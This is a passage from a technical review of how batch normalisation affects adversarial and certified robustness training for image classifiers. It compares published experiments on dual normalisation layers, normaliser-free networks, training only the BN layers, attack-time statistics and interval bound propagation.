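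The shift may still be harmful. The earlier gains from refreshing statistics on corrupted images were large, and the shift may also explain some of the 7 points lost to random noise here. But matching the overall means and variances is different from undoing a perturbation that an attacker has fitted to one image.

### Two tasks instead of two distributions

Zhang and colleagues replace the two-domain hypothesis with a *two-task hypothesis*. They argue that mixed training requires one network to be accurate on clean images and to resist attacks, and that these two tasks need different functions. On this view, dual BN helps because it gives each task some parameters of its own, so the location of those parameters in the network should matter less than whether each task has them.

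They tested this by sharing every BN layer and giving each task its own final linear classifier. At 16 levels, the classifier for attacked images scored 16.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 0.5% for the fully shared network and 22.5% for dual BN. The classifier for clean images reached 91.4% clean accuracy with almost no robustness. So separating the tasks at the final classifier also works, though less well than separating them in the BN layers.

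The vision transformer of Rebuffi and colleagues is a more extreme case. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of vectors, one of which, the *classification token*, is learned and doesn't come from the image. They trained one version of this token for clean images and another for attacked images, and shared all the other parameters. The second token adds 768 parameters to a network of 86 million. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with 40-step PGD at a budget of 4 levels.

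| Training | Clean, clean mode | Clean, robust mode | Under PGD, robust mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | – | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Mixed, separate normalisation parameters | 83.6 | 77.7 | 50.0 |
| Mixed, separate classification token | 83.6 | 77.7 | 49.9 |

The fully shared network scored 0% under the same attack. Nothing in this architecture depends on the batch, so mixed batch statistics can't have caused the failure.

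One drawback of separate parameters is that the user must choose a mode without knowing whether an image has been attacked. Rebuffi and colleagues found that averaging the two sets of parameters gives a working network between the two modes, so the user can trade clean accuracy for robustness by adjusting one number. Another drawback is that the robust mode is weaker than pure adversarial training. Under a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack, their best mixed network was 49.6% accurate, compared with 54.2% for the network trained only on attacked images.

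The two-task account also predicts that one set of parameters could suffice if training kept the tasks from diverging. Zhang and colleagues returned to a single ordinary BN and added a penalty on the difference between the network's predicted probabilities for a clean image and its attacked version. At 16 levels, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, slightly above dual BN, and clean accuracy was 68.9% against 61.8%. The batch statistics were mixed throughout, so mixing them can't be what prevents robustness in that setting.

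Xie and Yuille had earlier had less success with a similar penalty on ImageNet, which pulls together the logits of each clean and attacked pair. With a single BN, the penalty raised robust accuracy only from 20.9% to 23.0%, while dual BN with the same penalty reached 35.3%. The two studies differ in dataset, architecture and form of penalty, and perhaps in the penalty's relative weight. The CIFAR-10 result shows that a single BN can be enough, but it does not establish this at ImageNet scale.

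The two-task hypothesis is also loose. Almost any benefit from separate parameters would support it, and it doesn't predict how many separate parameters a network needs or why separate statistics alone worked at 8 levels. One guess is that normalising each kind of image separately removes the small difference in means that would otherwise let the network tell them apart, so it has to learn features that work for both.

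### Removing the layer altogether

If mixed statistics were the obstacle, a network without BN would not need a second set of layers to train on both clean and attacked images. NoFrost (normaliser-free robust training), a 2022 method, is based on this idea.

It builds on *normaliser-free networks*, which are residual networks designed to train well without normalising their activations. They instead standardise the weights of each convolution and multiply each block's correction by a small constant before adding it to the block's input. If each correction has a variance of 1 and the constant is 0.2, a block adds 0.04 to the variance of the activations, so fifty blocks raise it from 1 to 3 instead of doubling it fifty times.

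On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, NoFrost reached a clean accuracy of 74.06%, only 2.00 points below standard training, while adversarial training with BN reached 59.28%. NoFrost's result would be remarkable if the network were also as robust as a conventional adversarially trained one.

Rebuffi and colleagues state that removing BN to avoid mixed batch statistics hurts robustness against stronger attacks, though they cite a discussion on the project's code page rather than a published experiment. Their own results support this claim. Networks with layer or group normalisation also avoid mixed batch statistics, and with fully shared parameters they lost most or all of their robustness in mixed training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the fully shared network at 16 levels had 93.7% clean accuracy, about the same as a standard network. It seemed reasonably robust under 10-step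 PGD, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% under AutoAttack.

A network can always gain clean accuracy by giving up robustness, so high clean accuracy after mixed training can be a warning sign, and comparison with the 59.28% baseline isn't enough to judge NoFrost. A fair test would run AutoAttack on NoFrost and on two BN networks trained with the same attack for the same number of updates, one with dual BN and one trained only on attacked images.

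## The view that batch normalisation is harmless or helpful in adversarial training

Almost all the evidence against BN comes from networks trained on clean images, either alone or mixed with attacked ones. The case against BN is much weaker when every training image is attacked. In that setting, BN seems to do little harm to robust accuracy and, in several experiments, improves it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommended BN for extending adversarial training from small models to ImageNet, although with mixed batches. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, the NoFrost paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, argues for removing BN, but because it handles the mixture of clean and attacked images poorly.

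### Why the harm might disappear

Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with and without BN, and tracked clean accuracy, robust accuracy and LIGS, their measure of how steady the pixel gradient is near an image. Under pure adversarial training, unlike standard training, LIGS stayed close to 1 with or without BN, and BN did not affect robust accuracy.

Their explanation is that adversarial training explicitly discards non-robust features. A network that relies on these features gets a high loss on attacked images, so training pushes it away from them. BN may still make them easier to use, but using them no longer lowers the training loss. The same reasoning applies to amplification: a high gain on a fragile channel raises the training loss, so training favours lowering $\gamma$ or shifting the weights away from that channel.

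This evidence is fairly thin. It consists mainly of training curves for one small network, and a difference of a point or two would be hard to see on them. The argument also covers only the kind of perturbation the network trained on, and a pattern that survives changes of 8 levels may not survive changes of 16.

### More stable training

Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, make the stronger claim that BN improves adversarial training. Their main network has five convolutional layers, one hidden fully connected layer and 17 million parameters. They compared versions with and without a BN layer before every ReLU. They trained both on attacked images only, using 10-step PGD for CIFAR-10 and 40-step PGD for MNIST, with a training budget slightly above the test budget. They also trained an 18-layer ResNet, with equal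 training and test budgets.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, first without BN and then with it. PGD took 200 steps against the convolutional network and 10 against the ResNet.

| Network | Test budget in levels | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 8 | 65.1 / 75.5 | 39.2 / 43.2 | 34.5 / 39.4 |
| Convolutional | 10 | 55.8 / 69.1 | 34.2 / 39.2 | 28.5 / 33.6 |
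| Convolutional | 16 | 38.9 / 54.2 | 23.9 / 28.9 | 16.9 / 22.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 16 | 55.8 / 66.4 | 29.8 / 34.0 | 21.3 / 24.3 |

BN raises accuracy in every case, by 10 to 15 points on clean images and by 3 to 6 under AutoAttack. Because the gains hold under AutoAttack, gradient masking is a less likely explanation than if the models had been tested only with PGD.

On MNIST, when both networks trained successfully, accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly higher with BN, at 97.5% compared with 96.9% for a budget of 0.2 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1). With a training budget of 0.4, the network without BN failed to train, while the BN version trained normally and reached 94.1% at a test budget of 0.3.

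The CIFAR-10 figures look different as a share of the images that each network classifies correctly to begin with. At 8 levels, 53% of those images survive AutoAttack without BN and 52% with it. At 16 levels the shares are 43% and 41% for the convolutional network, and 38% and 37% for the ResNet. So BN doesn't make the network's correct answers any sturdier. It gives the network more correct answers to start from, and about the usual proportion of them survive. (The extra images are probably harder ones, which may explain why the share falls slightly.)

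This partly reconciles the two studies. Benz and colleagues also noticed that robust accuracy closely follows clean accuracy in adversarial training, so BN should improve robustness mainly when the network struggles to learn the task without it. Training gets harder as the budget grows, and the gains that Sridhar and colleagues measured also grow slightly.

To explain why training without BN struggles, Sridhar and colleagues recorded the size of the gradient and the largest eigenvalue of the *Hessian*, which measures the sharpest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Both were far lower with BN. The mean and variance of the deepest activations also varied widely from batch to batch without BN, and much less with it. They conclude that internal covariate shift matters in adversarial training, although Santurkar and colleagues had dismissed it as an explanation for standard training.

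The curvature result is plausible and matches what Santurkar and colleagues found for clean images. The covariate-shift result is less convincing because BN directly sets the mean and variance of its output, so steadier values are nearly guaranteed. Repeating Santurkar and colleagues' noise experiment under adversarial training would be a better test.

### How fair the comparison is

Sridhar and colleagues trained their convolutional networks with the Adam optimiser and no weight decay, and neither choice suits adversarial training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) varied one setting at a time in networks with BN, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Replacing ordinary gradient descent with Adam lowered a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 48.5% to 44.0%. Reducing weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 lowered a WideResNet's from 52.2% to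 46.4%. Each drop is about as large as the benefit that Sridhar and colleagues attribute to BN, so that benefit might shrink or grow with better training settings.

Their ResNet comparison avoids both problems, since it used ordinary gradient descent with a weight decay of 0.0005, and BN still added 3 points. But the unnormalised version is a standard ResNet with the BN layers deleted, without Fixup initialisation or any other substitute, and it was trained at the same learning rate. The experiment therefore shows the loss from removing BN without replacing it, whereas a designer could use a substitute.

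Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that raising the attack budget gradually during training also prevents the collapse on MNIST. The benefit of BN depends on the size of the network. On MNIST at a budget of 0.2, BN raised accuracy under PGD from 92.9% to 97.0% for a small convolutional network, but only by about half a percentage point for a medium or large one.

The need for depth in adversarial training is another reason to keep BN. Xie and Yuille found that networks considered deep for ordinary classification, such as ResNet-152, are still shallow for adversarial training, and that adding layers makes them clearly more robust. Networks that deep need BN or a substitute such as Fixup, which Zhang, Dauphin and Ma tested on clean images.

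Sridhar and colleagues call the improvement universal, but it did not appear in two of their own tests. Both used the ResNet at 16 levels and brought clean images back into training. The first used *TRADES*, a training method that combines the loss on clean images with a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for clean and attacked versions. AutoAttack accuracy was 17.3% without BN and 17.2% with BN. The second used mixed training with equal weights, where BN lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 16.5% to 12.5% and clean accuracy from 81.1% to 51.3%.

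### Training only the BN layers

BN's affine parameters are a tiny fraction of a network's parameters, about 0.15% in a 20-layer ResNet. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele tested how much robustness these parameters can provide. They took a ResNet-20 trained normally on CIFAR-10, froze its convolutions, and adversarially trained only the BN layers, using 10-step PGD at 8 levels. For comparison, they also trained only the BN layers of a network whose convolutions kept their random initial weights.

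The table gives accuracy in per cent. The AutoAttack column comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of 2 or 3 points mean little.

| Starting point | What adversarial training changed | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | nothing | 95.9 | 0.2 |
| Standard network | running statistics | 93.7 | 0.4 |
| Standard network | affine parameters | 22.9 | 14.7 |
| Standard network | statistics and affine parameters | 70.3 | 29.5 |
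| Standard network | the same, plus first and last layers | 73.1 | 31.8 |
| Random weights | BN layers | 56.7 | 2.0 |
| Random weights | BN layers, plus first and last layers | 64.8 | 1.9 |
| Random weights | everything | 82.3 | 41.6 |

Changing 0.15% of the parameters gets the network about 70% of the way to the robust accuracy of full adversarial training, but lowers clean accuracy by 26 points. So a standard network must already contain filters that a robust classifier can use. Random filters don't work for this, even though training only the BN layers can turn them into a classifier that gets more than half of clean images right.

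Updating the running statistics on attacked images does not help by itself, which is further evidence that wrong statistics do not cause most of the vulnerability after standard training. Changing only the affine parameters breaks the network, probably because the stored statistics then describe activations it no longer produces. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar failure when they combined one set of affine parameters with statistics computed under another.

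This result conflicts with that of Xie and Yuille, who got no robustness from a clean ImageNet network in the same way. The most likely explanation is that a standard network has enough moderately robust filters to handle ten classes with perturbations of 8 levels, but too few for 1,000 classes with perturbations of 16.

Walter and his co-authors think the BN layers work by switching off fragile features. They found that the average channel gain was lower after fine-tuning in most layers, by 0.18 overall. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. A gain can be negative, which reverses a channel instead of switching it off, so a lower average doesn't necessarily mean gains closer to zero. The offset can also switch off a channel, by keeping the input to ReLU below zero. A more direct test would be to delete the channels with the smallest gains and measure robust accuracy again.

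Zeise and Vlaar study the same question in a 2025 workshop paper. They use *partial adversarial training*, in which different parts of a network are trained in different ways, and vary how the BN layers are optimised during and after pretraining. They were motivated partly by earlier findings that layers contribute unequally to robustness and that deeper layers overfit more during adversarial training. They claim in the title that BN layers have an "outsized effect", and the ResNet-20 results above show how large such an effect can be. This would not be evidence for or against using BN, because a few parameters with great influence over robustness can raise or lower it depending on how they are trained.

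### Which statistics to use while making the attacks

At every step of adversarial training, PGD computes gradients through the BN layers, which can use either batch statistics (batch mode) or running statistics (running mode) during the attack. Mądry and colleagues used batch mode, while the original TRADES code used running mode.

In batch mode, each pass through the network also updates the stored averages. A common setting gives the newest pass a weight of one tenth. With a 10-step attack followed by the weight update, every mini-batch passes through the network 11 times. Its final attacked version supplies 10% of the stored averages, the ten partly attacked versions supply 59%, and all earlier mini-batches together supply 31%. The network will use these averages at inference, although they mostly describe one mini-batch at intermediate stages of attack.

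Pang and colleagues compared using batch mode and running mode during the attack, in six architectures on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with batch mode listed first.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.5 / 83.5 | 48.5 / 48.8 |
| SENet-18 | 82.2 / 84.1 | 48.7 / 49.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.4 / 86.3 | 51.6 / 51.2 |
| GoogleNet | 84.0 / 85.3 | 48.7 / 48.8 |
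| DPN26 | 83.7 / 84.6 | 48.5 / 48.3 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.1 / 87.4 | 52.2 / 51.9 |

Running mode improved clean accuracy in all six, by 1.2 points on average, and left AutoAttack accuracy unchanged. With TRADES and two faster forms of adversarial training, clean accuracy also rose every time, by 0.1 to 1.4 points, while AutoAttack accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +1.1 points. Pang and colleagues recommend running mode and give the blurred averages as the reason.

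Another possible reason is a weaker attack during training. If PGD attacks the network with its running statistics and the weight update then uses batch statistics, the perturbation was made for a slightly different function and may be a little less damaging. Training against a weaker attack usually raises clean accuracy, but it should also reduce robustness somewhat. There is little sign of that here, so the blurring explanation seems somewhat more likely. Running the attack in batch mode without recording the intermediate statistics would distinguish between the two explanations.

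In Galloway and colleagues' BN networks, robustness after standard training fell as the batch size grew. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 adversarially with batches of 64, 128, 256 and 512 images, scaling the learning rate in proportion, and accuracy under 10-step PGD was 52.5%, 53.6%, 52.5% and 53.4% respectively. These results show no trend, so the decline doesn't seem to carry over to adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

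### Certified training

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A *verifier* computes bounds on the logits that hold for every perturbation within the budget. An image is certified if the correct class has the highest logit even in the worst case. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that are certified. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and gradient masking can't inflate it.

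The simplest method is *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it.

1. With a budget of 8, a pixel value of 100 becomes the interval from 92 to 108.
2. A linear layer finds its lowest possible output by combining the lower ends of inputs that have positive weights with the upper ends of those that have negative weights. It finds the highest output the other way round.
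3. ReLU replaces any negative end with zero.
4. At the output, the verifier compares the lowest possible logit of the right class with the highest possible logits of the others.

*Certified training* uses these worst-case logits in the loss. The network then learns to keep its intervals narrow as well as to classify correctly.

BN is easy to include if its statistics are constants. It shifts both ends of the interval and multiplies them by the gain, swapping the ends if the gain is negative. With a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 2, $\gamma$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0, the interval from 1 to 3 becomes −1.5 to −0.5. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, it becomes −6 to −2, which is twice as wide as the original. BN can therefore loosen the bounds, as *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out. This is the same amplification problem, but here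 the training loss explicitly includes it.

IBP usually takes the mean and variance from the clean mini-batch and applies them to the clean activations and to both ends of each interval. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that this is why IBP, which also trains on clean and worst-case losses together, avoids the problems BN has in mixed training. *SHIELD* (2025), a defence for networks that learn incrementally, instead computes the statistics from the pooled lower and upper ends. Suppose two images have activations of 0 and 2, and each can move by 2 either way. The clean standard deviation is 1, so normalising leaves each interval 4 wide. The pooled values are −2, 2, 0 and 4, and their standard deviation of 2.24 reduces the width to 1.8. But the distance between the two clean activations shrinks by the same factor, so pooling doesn't by itself make the images easier to tell apart.

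Shi and colleagues tested BN in a 7-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, with ordinary IBP training and five runs per version. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| BN layers | Clean, 70 epochs | Certified, 70 epochs | Clean, 160 epochs | Certified, 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 29.8 | 42.9 | 30.6 |
| After convolutions | 38.1 | 28.9 | 42.8 | 30.8 |
| After convolutions and hidden fully connected layer | 41.3 | 30.1 | 46.2 | 33.0 |

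Full BN adds 2.4 points of certified accuracy and 3.3 points of clean accuracy with the longer schedule, well beyond the variation between runs, but makes little difference with the shorter one. Using BN only after the convolutions does not help with either schedule, so the whole gain depends on one additional BN layer that earlier designs omitted.

They explain that if the upper end of a ReLU unit's interval is below zero, the unit outputs exactly zero for every allowed perturbation, so its output interval has no width. IBP training therefore favours switching units off, but a network with too many dead units can't represent much. With their improved initialisation and regularisers, adding BN reduced the share of units that were always off from 90.6% to 75.9% and raised certified accuracy from 30.1% to 34.4%.

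Shi and colleagues also tested the two halves of the BN formula separately. Subtracting the mean without rescaling gave a certified accuracy of 31.9%, and rescaling without subtracting the mean gave 32.2%. The two halves contribute about equally, and using both works better than using either alone. Centring has an obvious mechanism, since it moves intervals back towards zero. For rescaling, they can only conjecture that easier optimisation makes the network less likely to switch its units off.

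Sridhar and colleagues got similar results with IBP and their own convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, BN raised certified accuracy from 43.3% to 46.2% at 2 levels, from 25.3% to 27.1% at 8 and from 19.7% to 24.4% at 10. Accuracy under 200-step PGD also rose, for instance from 31.2% to 34.8% at 8 levels. Because both the lower bound on robust accuracy (certified accuracy) and the upper bound (accuracy under PGD) rose, the BN networks are probably more robust, not just easier to verify.

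At 8 and 10 levels, IBP with BN also slightly beat *CROWN-IBP*, a method with tighter bounds that take more computation, and trained in about a fifth of the time. The comparison was unfair because the CROWN-IBP network had no BN. When Shi and colleagues added BN to CROWN-IBP, its certified accuracy rose from 32.0% to 33.1%, or from 23.9% to 31.2% in a version that needs less computation.

More recent work includes BN as a matter of course. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) built *CTBENCH*, a common library and benchmark for certified training with BN built in. They found two faults in how earlier code handled the layer. Some programs split a mini-batch into pieces to save memory and normalised each piece with its own statistics. Others ran PGD with running statistics but computed the clean loss with batch statistics, so the network effectively changed mid-step. *CTBENCH* sets the statistics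 once per mini-batch and uses them for every computation on that batch.

That seems to contradict Pang and colleagues' advice to use running statistics during the attack, but both methods stop half-finished attacks from affecting the stored averages.

The benchmark has no networks without BN, but it shows that BN is compatible with provable robustness, at least at the modest levels that current methods reach. On CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, the IBP network had a certified accuracy of 35.3% and an accuracy under attack of 35.5%, which puts its true robust accuracy within a narrow range. Its clean accuracy was only 48.5%. A PGD-trained network of the same architecture reached 78.7% on clean images and 35.9% under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified none of the tested images within its time limit.

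### Why leaderboards can't settle the question

Rankings of published models on RobustBench and similar leaderboards don't isolate the effect of the normalisation layer, which usually comes with the architecture. A WideResNet normally has BN and a vision transformer has layer normalisation, but the two also differ in size, operations and often training data, so a difference in rank can't be attributed to the normalisation.

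Even models with the same architecture are trained with different settings. Pang and colleagues listed the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10 and found different learning rates, batch sizes, training lengths and weight decay. Weight decay alone can change a ranking. When they raised it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 for a WideResNet-34-20 trained with TRADES, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.6% to 54.4%, enough to pass the best comparable results on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time. BN's measured effect in pure adversarial training is about as large as that gain or smaller.

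Leaderboard results are also subject to a selection effect, because researchers have spent years tuning recipes for networks with BN and far less time on networks without it. If BN models filled a leaderboard, we would know that the layer doesn't prevent state-of-the-art robustness, but not how well the same models would do without it after equal tuning.
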